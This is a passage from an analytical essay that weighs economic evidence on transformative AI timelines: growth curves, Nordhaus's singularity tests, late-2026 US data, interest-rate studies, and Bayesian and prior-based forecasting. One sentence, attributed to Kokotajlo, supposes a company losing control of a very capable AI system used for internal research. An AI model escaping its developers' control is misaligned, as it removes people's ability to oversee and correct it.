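This reply holds even if the ancient figures are wrong in their details. An economy that grew by 3% a year for a thousand years would become nearly seven trillion times larger. If the world economy had grown that fast since 1019, its output that year would have been about $11. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of history, whether it later sped up smoothly or in jumps.

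Christiano takes a similar position, although he finds smooth acceleration more plausible than many critics do. He thinks periods of acceleration occur somewhat randomly, and that the time until the next one tends to be a small multiple of the economy's current doubling time. That doubling time is about 20 years, so another acceleration this century would be quite possible, but its timing would be uncertain by several decades. He also thinks that decades of slowing growth have raised the chance of stagnation.

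Christiano says that history alone suggests "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will soon take off. He considers even this an important change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and it leads him to mostly dismiss the argument that this can't be the most important century because most centuries aren't. For anything more definite, he looks at what is happening in the technology itself.

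A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the growth record is no evidence of when transformative AI will come. The last century of data doesn't fit the accelerating curve, so the prediction depends on estimates of output thousands of years ago, which are little better than guesses. One reader of Davidson's objections added that building a growth model and calling its result an outside view was unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubted transformative AI.

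The sceptic seems to be right about dates. The same equation gives 30% growth in the 2040s, the 2070s or the next century, depending on the starting growth rate, and in each case it assumes a feedback that may not return until advanced AI exists. If a forecaster already has a date based on computing power or measured abilities, a similar answer from Roodman's curve is not a good reason to move that date towards 2037 or to feel more confident in it.

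## Whether today's ordinary growth counts against an early date

If transformative AI were only ten or twenty years away, one might expect the economy to show signs of it already. Machines would be taking over more work, productivity would be growing faster, and investors would be preparing for a much richer or more dangerous world. An ordinary-looking economy would then be evidence for a later date.

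In 2021, Davidson considered the objection to his own study that no sector of the economy shows explosive growth. He accepted this as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about two decades, but not later in the century. Those two decades end around 2041, so they include many of the dates that people now forecast from trends in AI.

### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus devised tests for whether an explosion in economic growth is approaching. He first circulated them in 2015, and the version published in 2021 still concluded that an explosion was not near. The details below come from the 2017 revision of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), which defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. That rate is also the lower end of Cotra's range for transformative AI.

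His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar assets that improve quickly. If *α* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, then

growth of output = *α* × (growth in the amount of capital + improvement in its quality) + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

Economists can't observe *α* directly, so they usually estimate it from capital's share of national income. If capital earns a third of income, an extra 10% of effective capital adds about 3.3% to output. If it earns 80%, the same increase adds 8%, and people can invest the extra output in more capital.

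The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines whether *α* rises. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses use more and more of the improving input, capital's share approaches 100%, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, labour becomes a bottleneck. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, kept labour constant and let capital improve by 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years.

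The table gives his results for the United States.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
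| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The overall ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive |
| Productivity accelerates outside information technology, even if statisticians miss gains within it | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

Even the positive results suggested a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At its recent rate of increase, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

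Data from 2026 barely change the first of those dates. Labour's share of output in American businesses outside farming fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If the non-labour share, now 47%, keeps rising at the rate Nordhaus measured, it will reach 80% in about 70 years, around 2097. Labour's record low is roughly in line with the old trend.

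Nordhaus designed the tests to detect a gradual takeover by information technology, and they do this well. Like the record of computing that Benjamin Jones cited, they are less informative about AI that can do jobs earlier software could not. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes Nordhaus's model as one specific set of assumptions among many.

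### Growth and AI spending in late 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In late November the government revised the third-quarter figure to 4.3% (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, though, since the rate fell from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2% in the fourth.

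Productivity, or output per hour of work, is more relevant because it should rise if machines are doing more of the work. It grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. A rate of 2.2% is also far below the growth that transformative AI would bring.

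The labour market shows little sign that machines are replacing people on a large scale. The Tribune reports that total hours worked rose at an annual rate of 0.1% in the third quarter. In September, employers had 7.5 million job openings and laid off 1.6 million people. Both figures were little changed. These totals could hide losses in particular occupations, but they could not hide the automation of most work.

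AI is easiest to see in investment. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. A columnist for Reuters cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. That is about $1.5 trillion a year, or a little over 1% of world output.

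Spending on AI is different from output produced with AI. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported chips. Statisticians add $10 billion to investment and subtract $6 billion for the imports, so American output rises by $4 billion. That $4 billion is the value of building the data centre, and what customers produce with it enters the statistics only when they produce it. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, its spending adds nothing to that year's growth, because the level of investment hasn't changed.

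In the third quarter, imports of chips and other AI-related goods offset part of the boom. Housing investment fell by 3.3%. Rainey says data centres squeezed out home building, whereas Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates. Both explanations may be true. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8% rate, so AI was not the only source of growth.

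The investment boom shows that companies expect to earn a lot from AI, though those expectations could prove wrong. It is much weaker evidence that AI is already making the rest of the economy more productive.

### What interest rates should show

Investors have reason to look beyond this year's output. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates show whether investors expect transformative AI.

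People who expect to be very rich in ten years have less reason to save now, because extra money will be worth less to them later. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract the remaining savings, so the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, should rise. The standard formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *σ* × *g*

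where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is expected growth, and *σ* measures how much people want to keep their spending even over time. The term *ρ* measures how much they prefer spending now to spending later, partly because they might die first. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, certain growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives 31%.

Nobody is certain about AI, so Chow and his co-authors also calculated how much different probabilities of transformative AI would raise the real interest rate on a 30-year loan made around the start of 2023. They assumed that transformative AI has an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year and a 15% chance of causing human extinction. The table shows the result for each forecast.

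| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

A rough calculation explains these numbers. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth very little to someone who will be dead or enormously rich by then, so its value depends mainly on the chance that transformative AI has not arrived. Cotra's yearly probabilities imply that this chance is 0.98^8 × 0.97^6 × 0.96^16, or about 37%. Investors would therefore pay about 37% as much for the bond as they otherwise would, which raises its annual return by ln(1/0.37)/30, or 3.3 percentage points. The full model gives 3.1. In general, the interest rate rises by roughly the average yearly chance of transformative AI, whether the result is wealth or extinction.

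At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%. The model predicted 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% using Cotra's dates for its arrival. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either thought such AI was unlikely for decades or were making a very expensive mistake.

Real interest rates are much better evidence against very early dates for transformative AI than against moderately early ones. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which the paper attributes mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would be easy to miss among movements of that size. The effect of a 50% chance within ten years would be easier to see, because real rates in the paper's data had never exceeded 5%.

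### Whether growth and interest rates move together

The argument depends on the link between expected growth and interest rates, and economists disagree about how strong that link is. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Because the periods overlap and the countries' economies move together, the data contain fewer independent observations than the charts appear to show.

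Their later paper adds survey forecasts of inflation from 89 countries and also finds that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. Some earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, mostly using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation. None of this evidence comes from an economy where people expected growth anywhere near 30%.

There is almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. The closest evidence is how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

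Growth might also not reduce saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of today's goods, rich people would soon have enough of them. But people might save hard now to afford a future treatment that added 50 healthy years of life.

### Who sets the price, and whether investors have noticed

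If only a few people expect to benefit from AI, everyone else might go on saving. Chow and colleagues reply that market prices reflect investors' expectations roughly in proportion to their wealth, so a rich minority has a large effect on prices. They add that economy-wide growth of 30% could not happen without widespread benefits. The first point is persuasive only if the future winners are already wealthy and behave as the model predicts.

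Competition for wealth could change households' behaviour. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's share of the AI workforce depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. In the model, even moderate versions of this assumption raise interest rates substantially before then. If households do compete in this way, low rates would be even stronger evidence against an early date.

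Another reply is that investors haven't thought about transformative AI. If so, anyone who has could profit by betting that long-term interest rates will rise. Chow and colleagues estimate that a three-percentage-point rise would reduce the value of American government bonds by at least $1 trillion. But such a bet could lose money for years before it paid off, a fund manager might be fired in the meantime, and someone who expected extinction would have no use for the winnings.

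By 2026, investors' ignorance of AI was no longer a good explanation. The Reuters columnist linked rising borrowing costs to the AI boom, while PIMCO, a large bond investor, argued that AI might lower rates. But investors can follow AI closely and still doubt that it will transform the economy.

The most direct test of investors' reactions is *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; latest version July 2026). Andrews and Farboodi examined how yields on American government bonds, the interest rates investors earn on them, changed around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released new AI models. They compared these changes with those around thousands of randomly chosen sets of dates.

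Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts that yields will rise if a release makes transformative AI seem closer. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases according to whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases for which forecasters had moved the date earlier. If releases had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur less than 1% of the time when measured over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and about 4% of the time when measured over 30. Both figures allow for the number of bonds tested.

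Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's basic model implies that an average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for good news about AI to make people expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save most of their income and want safe bonds. Faster growth might also improve the government's finances, which would make its debt safer.

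Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates the result further. It finds that yields fall after companies release closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, and rise after companies release open ones.

These studies make low interest rates weaker evidence against an early date. If faster AI progress lowers rates, low rates don't show that investors expect slow progress. But the studies measure small changes over a few weeks, and people might react very differently if they became convinced that growth was about to reach 30%.

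Current growth rates are hard to interpret for more ordinary reasons too. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that inflation had reached 3.6%, the war with Iran had sharply raised fuel prices, and the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September for the first time in three years.

### Why the signs might be missing

The usual reply to this objection is that businesses take time to adopt new technology. Slow adoption helps defend a forecast of what AI will be able to do by 2035, but not a forecast of 20% growth by then, because it would delay the growth too.

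A related explanation is the productivity J-curve, a term from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. When firms adopt a major new technology, they put a lot of effort into new methods and skills that official statistics mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, like the letter J. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce services worth $20 million a year. If the firm assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI and output falls to $19 million, measured productivity falls by 5%, although the five employees are creating something valuable. If all 100 later produce $22 million a year, measured productivity rises by 16% from that low, but the true improvement on the starting point is 10%.

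The J-curve could hide modest gains for several years, but it is unlikely to hide the start of explosive growth. Moving 5% of all workers to projects whose output isn't counted lowers measured growth by about five percentage points, but only in the year they move. To hide that much growth again the following year, firms would have to move another 5%.

A better reply is that a sector that doubles every year is hard to see in national statistics until it is large. In the table, the sector starts at 0.5% of output, and the rest of the economy is assumed to grow by 2% a year.

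| Year | Sector's size at year end (total output at the start = 100) | Sector's contribution, in points of starting output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 14.5% |
| 7 | 64 | 32 | 23.8% |

In the third year, the whole economy is still growing more slowly than the United States did in the third quarter of 2026. Four years later, growth is within Cotra's range for transformative AI.

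The example assumes that the sector's prices keep up with other prices. If its output doubles every year while its prices halve, customers spend the same amount on it, and it adds only about half a percentage point to growth each year. Computing has behaved somewhat like this for decades. Forecasters should therefore watch what customers spend on AI services as well as how many words or calculations the models produce. Seven doublings would also require enough chips, electricity and customers for a sector 128 times its original size.

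Kokotajlo instead regards output as a lagging measure, because it may be too late to influence the outcome before AI has any large effect on growth. For instance, a company might lose control of a very capable system that it was using only for its own research, while most businesses were still testing older models. This is a good reason not to wait for growth statistics before preparing, but it doesn't make 20% growth by any particular date more likely.

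### What to look for by 2030

Suppose growth rises smoothly from 3% a year in 2026 to 24% in 2041. That is three doublings in 15 years, so growth would reach about 6% by 2031. If it were to reach 24% by 2036 instead, it would pass 6% around the beginning of 2030. Ordinary growth at the end of the decade would therefore count heavily against a smooth acceleration on either schedule.

Averages over two or three years are the most useful figures, because quarterly growth is erratic. The thresholds below are rough judgements for the United States.

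| Measure by about 2030 | Would favour an early date | Would favour a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 4% a year or more, and rising | About 2% a year |
| Productivity outside the technology industry | Accelerating in many industries | No broad change |
| Customers' spending on AI services | Several per cent of output and still doubling every year or two | Levelling off while still a small share |
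| Labour's share of business output | Well below 50% and falling quickly | About 51%, as Nordhaus's trend implies |
| Investment in AI | Growing, and paid for by sales to customers | Falling because sales have disappointed |

Long-term interest rates deserve less weight than these measures until economists agree on whether AI should raise or lower them. Even so, a rise of several percentage points that inflation and government borrowing could not explain would be hard to dismiss.

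Fast growth in 2030 would support an early date more strongly than ordinary growth would count against one. In the example of the doubling sector, economic growth could be only 2.5% in 2030 and still reach 24% in 2036. But anyone who still expected transformative AI in 2036 after ordinary growth in 2030 would be relying on an abrupt change, and would need evidence from AI itself that one was coming.

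## How to put both kinds of evidence into one forecast

A forecast of explosive growth requires an estimate of when AI could cause it and a view of how the economy would respond. Suppose a forecaster called Maria has studied the trends in AI and gives a 60% chance that sufficient AI will exist by 2045, where "sufficient" means capable of making the economy grow by more than 30% a year if nothing else gets in the way. Her numbers are illustrative.

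### Multiplying the chances

Maria wants to know how likely it is that sufficient AI arrives by 2045 and that explosive growth follows within ten years. The rule is

P(AI and explosion) = P(AI) × P(explosion | AI)

where the upright bar means "given". The table shows the result for three views of the economy, all of which accept her 60% for AI.

| Chance of explosive growth, given sufficient AI | Chance of AI by 2045 followed by explosive growth |
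|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 33% | 20% |
| 60% | 36% |

Three people who agree on every fact about AI could still differ sixfold in their forecasts for the economy. Evidence about computing power and time horizons affects the 60%, while growth theory, including the argument over bottlenecks, affects the left-hand column. If a new AI model completes longer tasks, Maria might move from 60% to 65%, but she would learn little from it about how fast companies can build power stations.

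Both numbers have to refer to the same kind of AI. If Maria's 60% were for systems that can do month-long programming tasks, she would need a much lower chance of explosive growth given such systems. If it were for transformative AI in Cotra's sense, which already includes growth of 20–30% a year, the 60% would already include almost all of the economic discount, and applying it again would count the same doubts twice.

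The formula also leaves out explosive growth from causes other than AI. If sufficient AI doesn't arrive in time, Davidson gives a 2% chance that something else, such as computer emulations of human brains or radical biotechnology, causes explosive growth this century. He calls this his least stable number and says 5–10% could be reasonable. At 2%, other causes would add less than one percentage point to Maria's total.

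### Davidson's estimate, and what it can't support

Davidson used the same method for the whole century. In the main text of his study, he puts the chance that sufficient AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth then follows at more than one third. He multiplies these to conclude that the probability of explosive growth this century is more than 10%.

An appendix gives his best guesses, which are higher. He takes sufficient AI to be a "virtual worker", able to do anything that a top-quality person could do while working remotely. In some growth models the economy needs a few decades to reach 30% growth even with such AI, so he asks whether it will exist by 2080. He combines three estimates:

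| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's framework, with his own adjustments | 50% | 0.70 | 35 points |
| Survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 | 7 points |
| His own earlier study of comparable research goals | 15% | 0.15 | 2 points |

The total is 44%, which he rounds to 45%.

For the economy's response, he starts with the 80% weight he gives to theories in which new ideas are the main source of growth. He raises it to 90% because some rival theories also predict an explosion, then returns to 80% because all of these models might fail in an economy that no longer needs workers. He also allows a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck keeps growth below 30%. Multiplying 80% by the 75% chance of no such bottleneck gives 60%. He says he would have picked about 75% if he had chosen the final number directly, which suggests that his reasoning constrains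 it only loosely.

Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and his final figure for explosive growth is about 30%. His definition is demanding, since income per person must grow by more than 30% a year for over ten years. He gives about 8% to a smaller acceleration, 25% to growth near its recent rate and 40% to slower growth. The four figures total slightly more than 100% because of rounding. He says he might have put explosive growth at 15% or 60% on another day, and he considers only the lower bound of 10% robust.

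Citing this 30% as independent support from economics for Cotra's dates would count her work twice, because her framework supplies 35 of the 44 percentage points in his estimate for AI. If he had used her high estimate of 90% by 2080 instead of 50%, his chance of sufficient AI would have been 72% and his total about 43%, without any new evidence about economic growth.

The economics contributes the 60% and the finding that growth theory gives no strong reason to reject her dates. A forecaster with different AI evidence can keep or replace that 60% and discard the rest of his calculation.

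### Updating on ordinary growth

Maria arrived at 60% without considering that the economy still looks fairly normal. Suppose she thinks the probability of growth as ordinary as today's is 0.8 if sufficient AI is coming by 2045, and 0.95 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.95, or 0.84. Her original odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5, so her new odds are 1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26. That is a probability of about 56%.

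The absence of a boom lowered her forecast by only four points because she expected ordinary growth in either case. If growth had already been extraordinary, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.05, or 4, and her forecast would have risen from 60% to 86%.

The size of the update also depends on what she thinks AI would do to the economy. Suppose growth would look ordinary today in 70% of cases where AI later causes a growth explosion, and in 95% of all other cases. If she thinks AI has a 60% chance of causing an explosion, the probability of ordinary growth today given AI by 2045 is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.8, the same figure she started with. The table repeats the calculation for the other two views.

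| Chance that sufficient AI causes explosive growth | AI by 2045, after seeing ordinary growth | AI followed by explosive growth, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 6% → 4% |
| 33% | 58% | 20% → 15% |
| 60% | 56% | 36% → 29% |

Ordinary economic growth lowers the probability of explosive growth by a larger proportion than it lowers the probability of powerful AI. Someone who expects powerful AI to have modest economic effects learns almost nothing from growth statistics about how soon it will arrive, because the statistics would look much the same whether or not it was close.

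To justify a much stronger update, Maria would need a reason to think that signs should have appeared by now. One such reason is the passage of time. If growth is still ordinary in 2035, she might give that a probability of 0.5 if AI is coming by 2045 and 0.9 if it isn't, which would reduce her original 60% to 45%. Another is a belief that automation will spread gradually through the economy. More specific evidence, such as weak spending on AI services, could also justify a bigger change.

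Maria should judge the probability of the whole run of ordinary years at once, rather than apply the ratio of 0.84 again every year. Ten such updates would take 60% down to 21%, but the years are not independent pieces of evidence. If AI is going to arrive abruptly in 2044, all of the preceding years may look ordinary for the same reason.

She should also check whether her 60% already reflects the state of the economy. If she lowered her estimate from 65% because the world seemed too normal, she has already made this update.

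### A starting probability from comparable research goals

Maria reached 60% by looking at AI. To see how much that evidence changes her forecast, she needs to know what she should have believed without it. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI, but nothing about what the systems can do. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

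The simplest approach is a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. However, it would also have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is too high for the start of an ambitious research project.

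Davidson therefore uses a more general formula:

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success one would have given the first year of research, and *n* is the number of failed years since. The quantity *v* measures how firmly one holds that initial estimate. One can think of it as a number of "virtual successes", imaginary observations added to the real ones. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

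Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of *v* with an initial chance of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10. Davidson mostly sets *v* to 1.

The choice of *N* matters far more. He bases it on four groups of comparable cases:

| Comparable cases | Suggested chance of success in the first year | How informative he finds them |
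|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of established scientific fields | Above 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 on a cautious reading, 1 in 50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

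The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AI least. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and settles on 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With *N* at 300 and 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 is about 4%.

Years are a crude measure of effort, though, because far more people work on AI now than in 1970. If an attempt is instead a 1% increase in the total years that researchers have worked on AI, the chance by 2036 rises to about 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system, the chance is about 15%. Both quantities have been growing fast, so the years to 2036 contain unusually many attempts. Davidson combines the three versions, with an initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and gets a central estimate of 8%. The estimate is 1% with cautious inputs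 and 18% with aggressive ones.

### How the starting probability changes

The 8% assumes only that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. If nobody has built it by 2025 either, the estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%. In the version that counts years, the estimate falls mostly because 11 years are left instead of 16. Five more years without AGI only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369. The combined estimate falls by a larger proportion, presumably because the other two measures count so many attempts in those five years.

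In this framework, seventy years of failure to build human-level AI has only a small effect on the forecast. It is a good reason to doubt that AGI is almost certain within a decade, but it can't justify a chance as low as 1% unless one thought in 1956 that the problem would probably take many centuries. So people overstate the evidence when they say that human-level AI can't be close because researchers have been promising it since the 1950s.

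Davidson deliberately left recent AI progress out of the estimate, but accepts that for some people it is the most important evidence. It has to be added afterwards, using a likelihood ratio. Suppose Maria thinks AI agents are ten times more likely to complete week-long tasks in 2026 if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't. Odds of 4.6 to 95.4 then become 46 to 95.4, a probability of about 33%.

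Reasonable people will disagree about whether ten is the right number, because nobody has seen other worlds in which AGI did or didn't follow. The version based on computation already treats the growth of computing power as extra attempts, so Maria would be double counting if she also treated that growth as a sign of progress. Her likelihood ratio should reflect only what the systems can do beyond what she would have expected from the amount of computation.

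A reviewer of the study objected to expressing this much uncertainty as one probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin with an unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, although a gambler might reasonably treat them differently. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted forecasts and choose the action that limits how much one could regret it.

The difference can matter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose preparing for AI is worth 3 if AI is near and nothing if it is far off, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. AI is near in one of five equally credible forecasts. Preparing is then worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value won't prepare. But the largest possible regret is 2 for not preparing and only 1 for preparing, so someone who wants to limit their largest regret will prepare.

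The objection is persuasive about decisions but weaker about the forecast. Maria can still say 33% if she adds that other defensible inputs would have given her 5% or 60%. The reviewer's other complaint is harder to answer. Further thought kept turning up relevant factors, so there are probably others that nobody has considered, and a range of 1% to 18% doesn't account for them.

### Averaging rival forecasts

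Sometimes a forecaster has two forecasts of the same event but cannot examine the evidence and assumptions behind them. Suppose one adviser tells Maria that the chance of explosive growth by 2060 is 50%, and another says 5%. The simple average, 27.5%, is correct if she thinks that exactly one adviser has the right model and that each is equally likely to be that one.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The advisers' odds are 1 and 1/19, and the square root of their product is 0.229, which is a probability of 18.7%. An advantage of this method is that if both advisers see the same new evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio, the combined odds change by exactly that ratio. But one extreme opinion can dominate. If the sceptical adviser said 0.01% instead of 5%, the geometric method would give 1%, while the plain average would still be 25%. The method therefore works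 well when both advisers choose their small probabilities carefully, but badly when a model gives a tiny probability only because it has left something out. Roodman's model does this when it gives a probability of 1 in 10^69 that growth never explodes.

The weights in a plain average have to change as evidence comes in. Davidson illustrates this with a button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, with equal weight on each theory. If the weights stay fixed, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of hearing at least one in three presses. That contradicts the 50% chance that the button never makes a sound. Giving the "never" theory more weight after each silent press removes the contradiction. Similarly, if one forecast gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2020 and another gave 1%, equal starting weights should have become about 17% and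 83% when 2020 ended without it.

Averaging two forecasts is wrong when one already contains the other. Maria puts the chance of sufficient AI by 2045 at 60%. If she accepts the highest figure for the economy's response, she gets a 36% chance that such AI arrives and explosive growth follows. The 36% is the 60% discounted for everything that could keep growth down, so averaging the two to get 48% would remove half of that discount for no reason. Averaging Cotra's forecast with Davidson's total would be the same mistake.

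Averaging forecasts can also waste evidence. Suppose two people both start at 10%, study entirely separate evidence, and each end up at 30%. Each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Combining the two means multiplying the original odds by 3.9 twice, which gives about 62%. If both people had read the same papers, the combined forecast should stay at 30%. Most AI forecasters are closer to the second case, because their evidence overlaps.

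By this standard, it was slightly odd for Davidson to average his 15% estimate from comparable research goals with Cotra's framework. He describes that estimate as a starting point for people who have not yet looked at evidence about AI, so one would expect him to update it on her evidence instead. Averaging does make sense if there is a 15% chance that her framework and the survey are both worthless, because he would then be back at his starting point. The choice makes little difference, since leaving out the 15% estimate would have raised his forecast from 44% to 49%.

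### The dispute over outside views

The estimate from comparable research goals and a curve fitted to ten thousand years of economic output are both outside views. Forecasters disagree about how much such evidence should raise or lower the forecast of someone who has studied AI directly.

Roodman defends outside views in his comments on Garfinkel's critique of the growth record. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast better when they also take an outside view, at least for the near future. Experts can take a weighted average of inside and outside views, and can also benefit less formally from what Roodman calls the "productive friction" of re-examining their assumptions. But he warns against making too much of the distinction between inside and outside views. A smooth growth curve and a series of separate growth modes are both outside views, and so, arguably, is a forecast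 based on colonies of bacteria.

Roodman's other point is that an unlikely but extreme outcome can greatly raise the average of a forecast. Suppose Maria is 98% sure that output in 2100 will be five times today's level, and gives a 2% chance to an explosion that makes it 1,000 times today's level. Her average forecast is nearly 25 times today's output, mostly because of the outcome she thinks is very unlikely. In Roodman's own model output can become infinite, so giving that outcome even a tiny probability makes the average infinite. This is a good reason to take an explosion seriously when deciding what to prepare for, but it doesn't show that one is likely or when it would happen. The infinite average also depends on a feature of the model that Roodman himself doesn't believe.

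Kokotajlo complains that people use "outside view" for too many things, including trend lines, analogies and deference to experts. The evidence that outside views improve forecasts comes largely from a narrower method, in which the forecaster counts how often something happened in a well-defined group of similar cases, so a loose analogy doesn't deserve the same trust just because it is also called an outside view. Yudkowsky objects that each side can pick a group of cases that favours its conclusion, then accuse the other of ignoring the outside view. He thinks the method works when a new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other, as when a student estimates when a thesis will be finished, but the arrival of machines that can do human work is not much like any earlier event.

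Davidson's inputs can produce forecasts that differ 24-fold even within one group of cases. In the version that counts years, an optimistic reading of what scientific fields achieve gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while his lower bound from the same group gives 0.5%. But he shows his choices and weights, so a critic can adjust them and see how the forecast changes. Yudkowsky's complaint applies more strongly to someone who treats a single comparison, such as the last 150 years of growth, as enough to settle the question.

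Karnofsky's question about the burden of proof is easier to answer with a starting probability. A forecaster who starts at 8% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11.5 to reach a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. The required ratio is 4.6 for a forecaster who starts at 18% and 99 for one who starts at 1%. If a founder starts with a one-in-a-million chance of building the next Google, it would take a ratio of about a million to raise that chance to 50%. AI forecasters do bear a burden of proof, but ordinary evidence can meet it.

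Maria has to justify her own forecast in a similar way. Epoch AI reports that the framework gives a probability of about 11% by 2050. To hold a forecast of 60% by 2045, she must think the evidence she has seen from AI is at least 12 times as likely if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't. If she can't explain why the ratio should be that high, she should lower her estimate.

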